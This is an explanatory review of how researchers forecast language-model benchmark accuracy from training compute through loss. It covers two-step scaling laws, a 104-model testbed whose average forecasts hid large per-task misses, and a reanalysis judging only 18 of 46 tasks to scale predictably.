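# Which benchmarks scale predictably when accuracy is forecast from compute through loss

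## How benchmark accuracy is forecast from compute through loss

Benchmark forecasting means estimating a large language model's accuracy on a benchmark before anyone trains the model. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the percentage the model answers correctly. To make a forecast, developers train a set of small models, fit curves to their results and extend those curves to the large model they plan to build, called the target model. The target differs from the small models mainly in compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in training. The usual approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. Training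 a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 3.95 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs.

Hardly anyone can afford to repeat a run of that size to test other settings, so developers make most of their choices on small models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) names three such choices: the architecture, the text corpus and the training recipe. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reliable forecast would also help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI gave a similar reason when it described GPT-4, saying that knowing roughly what a model will be able to do improves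 decisions about alignment and deployment.

### Why accuracy is harder to extrapolate than loss

A model's training loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. Validation loss is the same quantity measured on general text held out of training, such as a reserved part of C4, a corpus of web pages. It falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and forecasters can extend that curve to much larger amounts of compute. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a model card from the open project Marin, describes an example from Delphi, the project's graded series of models. The team registered a forecast for its largest run in advance, based on models that took 300 times less compute, and the final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast.

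A model's benchmark scores remain uncertain even when its loss is forecast well. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on general web text, and the ranking agreed only weakly with the models' scores on six hard benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). Those models came from different families and had received different kinds of further training. Loss predicts scores better within one family that shares a training recipe, and most forecasts are made within such a family.

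Extrapolating accuracy directly has two problems that extrapolating loss does not. Each question is scored as right or wrong, so a model can improve for a long time without its score changing. In the Delphi series, according to Marin, accuracy on the harder tests stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. A developer who has only small models therefore has only scores near chance, and many different curves fit those scores equally well.

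Accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 2% to 4%. If the probability of a wrong option rises from 3% to 5% at the same time, the loss on the right answer improves but the model still gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect in five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks by calculating how closely each question's score followed compute. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Only about 40% did once that probability was divided by the total for all the listed options, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Averaging over a thousand or more questions smooths out part of the noise, so a whole benchmark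 can still follow a curve when its individual questions do not.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks where performance improves steadily with scale, tasks where it levels off and tasks where it gets worse, even as validation loss keeps falling.

### The two steps

Forecasters commonly address these difficulties by first predicting a loss from the target model's size and training data, then converting that loss into accuracy. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) treats this as the traditional approach. The loss may be validation loss or task loss, which is specific to the benchmark. Task loss is the negative log-likelihood that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For example, one HellaSwag question describes a woman trying to bathe a dog. Its task loss depends only on how probable the model finds the correct ending, "gets the dog wet,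 then it runs away again", and not on the probabilities of the three wrong endings.

For step 1, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use a formula that earlier researchers developed for validation loss:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the predicted loss, and N and D are again parameters and training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the forecaster fits to the small models separately for each benchmark. A/N^α is the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the part that comes from limited data, and β sets how fast it shrinks as D grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

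The curve drops steeply at first and then flattens towards E. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a law in a single variable becomes a nearly straight line on log-log axes once the floor is subtracted. The exponents tend to be small, so large increases in compute reduce loss only modestly. With α = 0.20, making a model ten times larger shrinks the size term by only 37%. Some forecasters replace N and D with compute alone and fit L(C) = A/C^α + E. This version is simpler, but it predicts the same loss for a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly if both use the same amount of compute.

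Step 2 needs a link function, the curve from loss to accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Acc is accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1, and e is the base of natural logarithms. The constants a, b, k and L₀ again come from the small models. In practice a is negative, because accuracy falls as loss rises. The curve approaches an accuracy of b at very low loss and a + b at very high loss, where accuracy should be near the level of guessing. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between these two values and the curve is steepest, and k determines how steep it is.

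The fitted constants for HellaSwag show how the steps join. Step 1 is L = 11.23/N^0.20 + 60.37/D^0.26 + 0.50, and step 2 has a = −0.73, b = 0.99, k = 12.74 and L₀ = 0.77. A model with 190 million parameters and 3.8 billion tokens gets a predicted loss of about 0.94, which the sigmoid turns into an accuracy of about 33%. With 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion tokens the loss comes to about 0.65 and the accuracy to about 86%. (The published constants are rounded, which can shift that last figure by a few points, so this is an illustration and not the forecast itself.)

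The same constants determine how sensitive the accuracy forecast is to errors in the predicted loss. At the steepest part of the HellaSwag curve, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss moves the predicted accuracy by about 2.3 points. On MMLU, where k is 4.83, the same error moves it by about 0.9 points. Van Adrichem and colleagues had this problem on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. Their target model was close to the steepest part of the sigmoid, so small errors in the predicted loss became large errors in accuracy even though the sigmoid fitted well.

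The other common link is an exponential, which Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, apply to validation loss on C4:

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Err is the error rate, the share of questions the model gets wrong, averaged over a set of tasks. The constant ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss. The constants k (unrelated to the k of the sigmoid) and γ set how far and how fast errors fall as the loss improves. The curve stays near ε while loss is high, then falls more and more steeply as loss decreases. It does not level off again at low loss, so progress near a perfect score slows only because the loss cannot go below its floor E.

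Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) leave out loss and fit accuracy directly to compute in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They argue that each extra step adds its own error.

### The benchmarks and their answer formats

Twelve benchmarks recur in this literature, and ten of them are multiple-choice. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, lists the number of questions and answer options in each of the ten.

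| Benchmark | What it tests | Options | Chance level | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School, university and professional knowledge in 57 subjects | 4 | 25% | 14,042 |
| HellaSwag | Picking the sensible continuation of an everyday scene | 4 | 25% | 10,042 |
| ARC-Easy | Grade-school science | 4 | 25% | 2,376 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 4 | 25% | 1,172 |
| PIQA | Practical sense about physical objects | 2 | 50% | 1,838 |
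| CommonsenseQA | General knowledge of everyday life | 5 | 20% | 1,221 |
| Social IQa | People's motives and reactions | 3 | 33% | 1,954 |
| OpenBookQA | Applying elementary science facts | 4 | 25% | 500 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 2 | 50% | 3,270 |
| Winogrande | Which of two candidates fills a blank in a sentence | 2 | 50% | 1,267 |

A few ARC questions have three or five options. The remaining two benchmarks are not multiple-choice. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and the model must produce the exact final number. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks, and its usual score, pass@1, is the share of tasks the model solves with a single attempt.

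Chance level is the accuracy that guessing would give. It is practically zero for GSM8K and HumanEval, but on the other ten benchmarks guessing alone earns a substantial score. Krajewski and colleagues correct for this by computing (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random), where Q is the measured accuracy and Q_random is the chance level. Scores of 40% on a four-option test and 60% on PIQA, which has two options, both become 0.2, one fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero before it combines benchmarks.

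A test with answer options can be given to a model in two formats. In ranked classification, the prompt doesn't list the options. If the question is what Earth's core mostly consists of, an evaluator inserts "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" in turn as the answer and takes the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Long answers are less probable simply because they are long, so evaluators usually correct for length or for how common the phrase is in general. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all four options with letters, and the model has to pick a letter.

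Most forecasts use ranked classification because small models cannot yet answer by letter, as the multiple-choice format requires. Bhagia and colleagues note that this ability appears only at several billion parameters, and all of their small models are below that size. Larger models, however, often score much better when they answer by letter. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores for a single model, Mistral-7B. Including their own result, the scores range from 54.9% to 78.6%, with the highest in the multiple-choice format. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on its OLMo 2 models, gives each model's score in whichever format produced the better result. A forecast in ranked classification can therefore be exactly right and still be more than ten points below the score that a developer advertises.

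### How forecasts are scored

The simplest way to measure forecast error is in percentage points, as the difference between the forecast accuracy and the true accuracy. Many studies instead report relative error, which divides that difference by the true value, and the result depends on whether that value is the accuracy or the error rate. For example, the smaller of the two OLMo 2 models that Bhagia and colleagues forecast has a HellaSwag accuracy of about 82%, and their forecast missed by 1.2 points. That miss is about 1.4% of the model's accuracy but about 7% of its error rate, which is about 18%.

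On hard tests, by contrast, dividing by accuracy makes a small miss look large. Krajewski and colleagues missed by an average of 1.5 points on LBPP, a programming benchmark, but their relative error was 13.4% because the models solved only about 11% of the problems. As a share of the error rate, the same miss is under 2%. Gadre and colleagues divide by the error rate, while the other two groups divide by accuracy, so their percentages can't be compared without converting them first.

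Published errors are hard to compare even when they are all given in percentage points, because some forecasts are harder than others. Krajewski and colleagues forecast models that used at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest model in their fit. This ratio, the extrapolation distance, was roughly 80 for the smaller OLMo 2 model. Studies also differ in whether they score one benchmark or an average over many. In an average, a forecast that is too high on one task can cancel one that is too low on another.

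The errors of the two steps in a forecast can also cancel. The chained error, which is the error in accuracy after both steps, may then be smaller than the error of either step. On BoolQ, Bhagia and colleagues missed the task loss by 11.4% and the final accuracy by only 1.8%. It would be wrong to call this a success of the method, since nothing guarantees that the two errors will offset each other on the next model.

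### A good fit is not yet a good forecast

A curve can pass close to every small model and still miss the target model. The fitting error is the curve's distance from the small models, and it mostly shows that the formula is flexible enough to describe data the forecaster already has. The prediction error is the distance from the target model, which was not used in the fit. Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% in relative terms, but the prediction error grew to 10.64% when they removed the largest model from the data for step 2. The formula and the target were the same in both forecasts, so the precision of the first depended heavily on that one model. A smooth curve through small models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate, and the error on a held-out model is better evidence.

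All of these forecasts are for base models, which have been pretrained on general text and little else. Bhagia and colleagues stop before the final stage of OLMo 2's pretraining, and Gadre and colleagues leave later training out of their study. Developers then train a base model further to follow instructions and to reason, and they often let it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Both change its scores, by different amounts for different models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes large differences in reasoning and instruction following among models with similar training compute. The two-step method is also hard to apply to such models. Van Adrichem and colleagues plotted task loss against size for four families of models with this further training, and the points followed the step 1 curve so poorly that the researchers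 judged the method infeasible for them.

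## A 104-model testbed that forecast the average well and single tasks poorly

The question of which benchmarks scale predictably grew out of work on forecasting average performance. In 2024, Gadre and colleagues showed that a two-step forecast can predict a model's average error over many tasks very closely. Their forecasts for single tasks were far worse, and they left accurate per-task forecasts to future work.

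Scaling research at the time mostly dealt with compute-optimal models, whose parameter and token counts give the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Developers often prefer to train a smaller model on more tokens because it is cheaper to run. Gadre and colleagues call this over-training and measure it by the token multiplier M, the number of training tokens per parameter. An M of about 20 was near-optimal in their setup, while Meta's widely used Llama 2 7B had an M of about 290. They wanted one forecasting method that would work for both compute-optimal and over-trained models.

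### The testbed

The researchers trained 104 models with between 0.011 and 6.9 billion parameters on three public text corpora: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Most of the models come in four sizes, up to 0.411 billion parameters, and were trained on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter (M). On each corpus, the researchers also trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 6.9 billion. The 6.9B models, each trained on 138 billion tokens (M = 20), are the main forecasting targets.

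To find good settings for the small models, the researchers first trained 435 models, kept those with the best loss for their compute, and picked four configurations that closely followed the overall trend. A developer who skips this search may get less regular curves.

Gadre and colleagues tested every model on 46 tasks from LLM-Foundry, an evaluation software package. Their main results use the average error over the 17 tasks on which at least one 0.154B-parameter model scored 10 or more points above chance. These include ARC-Easy, BoolQ, CommonsenseQA, PIQA and LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. HellaSwag counts twice, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with ten. MMLU, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA didn't qualify.

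The filter admits a task if a 0.154B model passes after training on as many as 99 billion tokens, but the 0.154B model used in the fit was trained on only about 3 billion. A task can therefore qualify even when most of the models used to forecast it still score close to chance.

### From compute to average error

Step 1 uses the same formula for L(N, D) as Bhagia and colleagues but assumes that α and β are equal. The formula can then be written in terms of compute C and the token multiplier M:

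L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η)·C^−η

Here η is half of α, and a and b are rescaled versions of A and B. Since η doesn't depend on M, over-training shifts the curve without changing how fast the reducible part of the loss falls with compute.

Step 2 uses the exponential link Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL), where L is the validation loss on C4, whichever corpus the model trained on. Each training corpus gets its own pair of curves because models trained on C4 have the lowest C4 loss without a matching advantage on the tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a similar later finding that loss corresponds to capability across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, provided the pretraining data stays fixed.

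The fits use only six of the 104 models. Step 1 fits four constants to five models: the four small sizes at M = 20, plus the smallest at M = 320. Step 2 fits three constants to those five and a 1.4B model at M = 20. Training the models for step 1 took about 100 A100 GPU hours and training those for step 2 took about 1,000, compared with 17,000 for a single 6.9B model.

For RedPajama, the fitted constants in step 1 are E = 1.84, a = 212, b = 367 and η = 0.136. The 6.9B model used about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which gives a predicted loss of about 2.46. In step 2, ε = 0.857, k = 2.21 and γ = 0.715, so the predicted average error rate is about 48%. The 6.9B model used about 280 times as much compute as the largest model in the step 1 fit, but about 24 times as much as the largest in the step 2 fit, which also included a 1.4B model.

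### The results for the 6.9B models

Every figure below is relative to the true error rate.

| Training corpus | 17-task average | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag (no examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 81.96% |

The average error rate was about 48%, and the forecasts missed it by roughly 0.02 percentage points for RedPajama, 0.07 for C4 and 1.4 for RefinedWeb.

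The RedPajama figure makes the method look more accurate than it is. Gadre and colleagues missed that model's loss by 0.7%, which on the fitted link moves the average error by about half a point, some twenty times the final miss. The errors in the two steps must have almost canceled out. The average is also too coarse to support such a small figure. One of the 17 tasks, a BIG-bench test called Novel Concepts, has only 32 questions but the same weight as the others, so changing one answer on it would shift the average by 0.18 points. The RefinedWeb miss is a more realistic guide, as is the forecast for a 1.4B model trained on 900 billion RedPajama tokens, which was off by 3.6%, or nearly two points. That is still a good forecast for a model with more than 20 times the compute of anything in the step 2 fit.

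The errors on single tasks are much larger than the error on the average. If a model gets 30% of HellaSwag questions wrong, a relative error of 80% is a miss of 24 points, so the forecast error rate was either 54% or 6%. The published figures give the size of each miss but not its direction. Sampling noise can't explain a miss this large, since it moves the score by only about half a point on a test as large as HellaSwag.

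Forecast error also depends on the training corpus for every task in the table except LAMBADA, whose error is about the same on all three. The ARC-Easy forecast is fairly good on RedPajama and poor on the other two corpora. RefinedWeb gives the best forecast for OpenBookQA and the worst for HellaSwag. Single-task forecasts are no more accurate for models trained on C4 than for the rest, even though their validation loss comes from the same corpus as their training data.

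A small error on a single task can also be uninformative. An earlier version of the paper gave relative errors on MMLU of 2.82%, 0.12% and 0.77% for C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Gadre and colleagues describe MMLU performance at this scale as close to random chance. It is easy to forecast correctly that accuracy will stay near chance, but such a forecast doesn't help predict when accuracy will rise above it.

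### How misses cancel in an average

These invented numbers show how far opposite misses can hide behind an accurate average:

| Task | True error rate | Forecast error rate | Miss in points | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | +20 | 67% |
| B | 40% | 32% | −8 | 20% |
| C | 60% | 55% | −5 | 8% |
| D | 70% | 63% | −7 | 10% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |

The forecast of the average is perfect, yet a developer who cared about task A would have been misled by 20 points.

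Gadre and colleagues average the tasks first and then fit one curve, but the same logic applies. If each task had its own exponential link but all shared the same γ, fitting the average by least squares would give exactly the same forecast as fitting each task and averaging the forecasts. If γ differed between tasks, the two forecasts would match only approximately.

Averaging cancels more of the error when the misses on different tasks are unrelated. If 17 misses are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging shrinks them by a factor of about four (the square root of 17), so typical misses of 8 points leave about 2 points in the average. Misses with a common cause don't cancel. If step 1 predicts too low a loss, for instance, the forecasts for all the tasks become too optimistic. The accurate averages therefore suggest that step 1 worked well and that much of the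 single-task error came from the link between loss and accuracy on each task.

An accurate forecast of the average is little evidence that the forecast for any particular benchmark is accurate. The error in the average depends only on the sum of the task errors, which can cancel out, and a 24-point error on one of 17 tasks moves the average by just 1.4 points.

### What happens without the 1.4B model

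When Gadre and colleagues removed the 1.4B model from the step 2 fit, the relative error on RedPajama jumped to 10.64%, an absolute error of about 5 points. On RefinedWeb, the relative error rose from 2.94% to 15.79%, an absolute error of more than 7 points. On C4 it rose only from 0.14% to 0.42%, but a developer could not have known in advance on which corpus the forecast would stay accurate.

The fitted RedPajama curves show why the 1.4B model matters so much. They put the average error rate at about 56% for that model and 63% for the 0.411B model, the next largest in the fit. Without the 1.4B model, the link has to extend from 63% down to 48%, about twice as far as from 56%, over a range where the exponential is getting steeper. Step 1 predicts the loss well without using the 1.4B model, so the researchers recommend using more compute on the models for step 2 than on those for step 1.

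Strangely, removing the 1.4B model improved eight of the twelve single-task forecasts in the table. The HellaSwag error on RefinedWeb fell from 81.96% to 6.52%, and the ARC-Easy error on C4 fell from 28.96% to 0.92%. But the OpenBookQA error on C4 rose from 16.80% to 96.16%.

Data from a model closer to the target should improve a forecast. Since including it can make one worse by 75 percentage points, the remaining models were not enough to determine the curve, and the 6.52% for HellaSwag was probably luck. The table therefore mainly shows that fitting three constants to five or six models, through a loss measured on general web text, is a poor way to forecast HellaSwag. It is only weak evidence that the benchmark itself is unpredictable. Bhagia and colleagues missed by 1.2 points on the same benchmark with a different setup, which supports this reading.

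### Which tasks go into the average

The choice of 17 tasks could have made the forecast look more accurate than it is, so Gadre and colleagues varied how far above chance a task's score had to be for the task to count. With no threshold, the average covers all 46 tasks, and its relative error stays below 3% on every corpus. With stricter thresholds, the error stays below 10% until the threshold reaches about 35 points above chance, and it rises sharply at 40 points and above. They conclude that the method is stable across many choices of tasks, and that the error stays fairly stable even when 40 of the 46 are removed.

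"Stable" is a generous description, because on an average error rate near 48%, a relative error of 10% is almost 5 points, about as bad as the RedPajama forecast without the 1.4B model. The low error on all 46 tasks is also less impressive than it sounds, because tasks on which every model is guessing add an almost constant amount to the average and make it easier to forecast. An average can even be predictable when one of its tests is faulty. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, point out that Social IQa, one of the 46, had wrong answer labels in the software version used for at least some of these experiments.

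There is also no agreed formula for how an average score scales. Krajewski and colleagues note that when benchmarks follow different curves, it isn't clear what curve their mean should follow. In a pilot study, they still fitted the mean of ten benchmarks directly to compute, after excluding any model that scored less than 5 points above chance on at least one of them. Like the 17-task filter, this exclusion removes the region where forecasting is hardest.

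Averages remain useful for choosing between training recipes, where a developer mainly needs to rank the options correctly. For the nine models with at least 1.4 billion parameters, the forecast and true rankings on the 17-task average had a correlation of 0.88. But averaging still leaves some noise. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) used an eight-task average to compare batch sizes in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the task results varied substantially more than validation loss.

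Forecasting a single benchmark requires looking at that benchmark's own curve. Gadre and colleagues plotted all 46 benchmarks against C4 loss and found quite different shapes. ARC-Easy follows the exponential, a BIG-bench test of computer-science algorithms improves in a sudden step, and MathQA, a set of math word problems, stays around chance. The link from loss to error assumes an exponential, and even on ARC-Easy the forecast missed the error rate by more than a quarter of its value on two of the three corpora. Lourie and colleagues later sorted all 46 tasks by shape and judged only 18 predictable.

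## A reanalysis that found predictable scaling in 18 of 46 tasks

Gadre and colleagues found single tasks hard to forecast, but their main results give separate forecast errors for only four of them. Lourie and colleagues at New York University examined all 46, using the testbed's published results rather than training new models. Those results give each model's validation loss and its score on every task, and the group looked at how accuracy changed as the loss fell. They judged that 18 tasks (39%) scale predictably and 28 do not.

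Earlier research left it unclear how common irregular tasks are. Several groups had found that accuracy follows a nearly straight line once the loss is suitably transformed. Others had documented emergence, where models below a certain size stay near chance, and inverse scaling, where larger models do worse, but both could have been rare exceptions. In this testbed, most tasks scaled irregularly. Lourie and colleagues argue that the testbed is ordinary, since its training corpora, validation data and tasks all come from well-known sources.

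### Straight lines and five kinds of exception

In the best case, according to Lourie and colleagues, a task follows

f(y) = a·g(x) + b

Here x is the validation loss, y is the score, and a and b are fitted constants. The functions f and g are monotonic, meaning each only rises or only falls. The exponential link Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL) has this form, with g(L) = exp(−γL), so plotting the error rate against exp(−γL) instead of L gives a straight line. With the constants for the 17-task average on RedPajama, a drop in loss from 3.00 to 2.46 raises exp(−γL) from 0.117 to 0.172, and the error rate falls from about 60% to about 48%. Each further rise of 0.01 in exp(−γL) lowers the error rate by another 2.2 points. If a task follows such a line, a forecaster can easily extend it to lower losses.

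Lourie and colleagues fitted the exponential link to each task and printed its R² beside the plot. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the curve accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve that does no better than a flat line at the average. The researchers then sorted the tasks into six classes. This table illustrates each class with invented accuracies for five models with steadily lower loss, taking a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

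| Class | Definition | Invented accuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Accuracy rises with little scatter around the trend | 27, 30, 34, 40, 48 |
| Inverse | Accuracy falls as the loss improves | 34, 32, 29, 27, 24 |
| Nonmonotonic | Accuracy switches between rising and falling | 27, 33, 38, 31, 26 |
| Noisy | Accuracy rises, but with a lot of scatter | 27, 38, 30, 47, 41 |
| Trendless | Accuracy is flat, or too scattered to show a trend | 25, 24, 26, 25, 24 |
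| Breakthrough | Accuracy starts flat, jumps abruptly and levels off | 25, 25, 26, 58, 59 |

The five irregular classes don't all pose the same problem for a forecaster. A nonmonotonic or breakthrough curve has a structural break, a point beyond which the function that fit the earlier part of the curve no longer applies. Results from models on one side of the break are of little use for predicting performance on the other. A noisy task may have no break, and a longer test could make its trend clearer. A smooth decline could in principle be extrapolated as easily as a smooth rise, although on some tasks models first get worse with scale and then improve.

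In their text, Lourie and colleagues classify only CommonsenseQA by name, as nonmonotonic in this testbed. From the curve shapes that Gadre and colleagues described, ARC-Easy looks predictable, the computer-science algorithms test looks like a breakthrough task, and MathQA looks trendless.

### How much the 39% depends on judgment

Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by eye. Their definitions set no minimum R² for a task to count as predictable and no limit on how much scatter is "too much". They chose this approach so that their conclusions wouldn't depend on one particular formula. They concede that researchers might disagree about individual tasks, but point out that they might equally disagree about formal criteria.

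That is a reasonable defense, since R² would have sorted these tasks poorly. Their search limits for the constants allow only curves on which accuracy rises or stays flat as the loss falls. For an inverse task, the best such curve is a flat line, with an R² of about 0, however smoothly accuracy declines. A trendless task also gets an R² near 0, even if every model scores within a point of 25%, so that a forecast of 25% would be almost exactly right.

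Sorting by eye leaves some boundaries vague. Predictable and noisy tasks both improve and differ only in the amount of scatter, and a noisy task with somewhat more scatter becomes trendless. With few models, a noisy curve can also look nonmonotonic. Other researchers sorting the same plots could easily count 15 or 21 predictable tasks, but they would be unlikely to count 40. The conclusion that irregular curves are common in this testbed is therefore safer than the exact percentage.

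The count is also slightly uncertain. Lourie and colleagues say they left Social IQa out of their analyses because of wrong answer labels, yet they still report a total of 46, which is the number of tasks with Social IQa included. Removing it would give either 18 of 45 (40%) or 17 of 45 (38%).

### Curve shape and forecast error

A task's class describes the shape of its curve over the models in the testbed. It doesn't measure how far a forecast would miss, because Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks without forecasting a held-out target model. In an earlier version of their paper, they described the 39% as the share of tasks with a "close fit to linear scaling laws". In the published version, they call it the share with predictable scaling, which is easier to mistake for a statement about forecast accuracy.

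A task can have a regular curve and still be hard to forecast, as ARC-Easy was on two of the three corpora. A task that stays at chance has no trend but would be easy to forecast.

Tasks in the breakthrough class have curves that start flat, jump and level off. This shape is a sigmoid, which Bhagia and colleagues use as their link function, so a task can count as irregular in the reanalysis and still have the shape their method assumes. The exponential link can't level off at low loss, so it will fit these tasks badly. Lourie and colleagues exclude them from the predictable tasks, arguing that a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate.

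The mathematics supports them when all the small models lie on the flat part of the curve. At high loss, the sigmoid Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b is almost equal to

(a + b) − a·e^(kL₀)·e^(−kL)

which is an exponential in L. (The second term adds to the accuracy because a is negative.) The data at high loss can determine the floor a + b, the steepness k and the product a·e^(kL₀). They can't separate the two factors of that product, so they leave open how high the curve will eventually rise and where its midpoint lies.

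The HellaSwag constants from Bhagia and colleagues show how much this matters. Their sigmoid rises from 26% to 99%, with its midpoint at a task loss of 0.77. A second sigmoid with the same floor and steepness but half the rise levels off at 62.5%, and moving its midpoint to 0.824 keeps the product the same. At a loss of 0.94 the two curves give accuracies of 33.5% and 32.8%, too close for a developer whose best small model has that loss to choose between them. At a loss of 0.65 they give 86% and 59%.

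The difficulty largely disappears once a few models lie well past the midpoint. Whether a sigmoid task can be forecast therefore depends on which models the developer has trained. Counting all sigmoid tasks as failures makes 39% a somewhat low estimate of the share of tasks that a two-step forecast could handle.

### Tasks the models were too small to solve

Many of the 46 tasks are too hard for most models in the testbed. On the 29 tasks that failed the filter for the 17-task average, no model with 0.154 billion parameters scored 10 points above chance, however long Gadre and colleagues trained it. Of the 104 models, 72 are that size or smaller, so probably more than two thirds of the scores on those 29 tasks are within 10 points of chance. A flat curve on one of these tasks may only mean that accuracy hasn't started to improve yet.

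At least two of the 18 predictable tasks must come from the harder group, because CommonsenseQA is nonmonotonic and so at most 16 of the 17 tasks that passed the filter can be predictable. Whether a task is near chance or well above it at 0.154 billion parameters therefore doesn't determine whether its curve is regular.

Krajewski and colleagues found a similar pattern when they forecast accuracy directly from compute. Extrapolation became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by task, and the fits were brittle below it. Lourie and colleagues themselves attribute one flat BoolQ curve, from a different project, to a narrow range of models. The BoolQ trend is easier to see in the original testbed, which has a wider range of losses.

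The 39% figure still holds for a developer who has only these models and so can't forecast a task on which they all score at chance. But the figure depends on the models as well as the tasks, and it could rise if someone repeated the exercise with larger models.

Some of the scatter also comes from how short some tests are. In Gadre and colleagues' list, 15 of the 46 tasks have fewer than 300 questions. If a model's true accuracy on a certain kind of question is p, its score on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that is guessing, this is 2.9 points on one of the law-school admission tests, which has 230 four-option questions. It is 6.5 points on each half of WinoGender, a test of gender bias with 60 two-option questions per half, and 7.7 points on the 32 questions of Novel Concepts. On MMLU it is below 0.4 points. The scatter between models is somewhat smaller when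 they tend to get the same questions right. If accuracy on a short test improves by only five points over the whole range of models, noise of this size can hide the improvement, making the task look noisy or trendless even if the underlying ability grew smoothly.

The 46 tasks are also not a balanced sample of what developers want to forecast, so 18 of 46 is not a good estimate of the chance that the next benchmark will scale predictably. HellaSwag and MMLU each appear twice, with different numbers of worked examples, and a simple arithmetic test appears with and without spaces. Fifteen tasks come from BIG-bench, a large collection of mostly small and unusual tests, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that composite tests of that kind can look step-like or nonmonotonic even when other benchmarks scale smoothly. Even if the 46 tasks were a random sample, the true share that scales predictably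 could plausibly lie anywhere from roughly 26% to 54%.

### The authors' limits and advice

Lourie and colleagues took all their data from two existing projects, the testbed and a second set of models that they used to compare experimental settings, and they note that the two could share biases they missed. They also limit their finding that scaling laws are unreliable to "current practice". They think forecasting might improve as neural network training did, which was once notoriously hard but became routine as researchers learned how to design, initialize and optimize networks.

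They advise checking each task before relying on a forecast for it, by plotting the data and using standard regression diagnostics. If the misses form a pattern, such as too high at both ends and too low in the middle, that suggests the formula has the wrong shape. They also advise repeating the check in every new setting, since a task that scales cleanly in one may not in another. This is sensible, but it can't catch every problem. Results from the first three models look the same on a breakthrough task as on a trendless one, and a curve that will later turn downwards may look regular until it does.

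### How later papers have used the result

Krajewski and colleagues challenge the common view that benchmark accuracy can't be forecast reliably. They report that a simple law with two fitted constants describes accuracy well when the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. Their results are largely compatible with the reanalysis, which found predictable scaling in 39% of tasks. They studied fewer benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and they say their claims depend on the task, the compute range and the training data.

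In October 2026, Lourie and a partly different group returned to the figure in *Small-Scale Experiments*, writing that "as little as 39% of tasks scale reliably". This wording is looser than that of the original paper, which found the 39% in one particular setting and explicitly warned against applying such results to others. They suggest that the tuning problems of loss forecasts also affect forecasts of benchmark scores, and are worse there. Their own experiments show how serious these problems can be in very small models, with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 configurations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the batch size) at each scale, no scaling law for loss was visible. With 64 a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and only with 256 did it become accurate.

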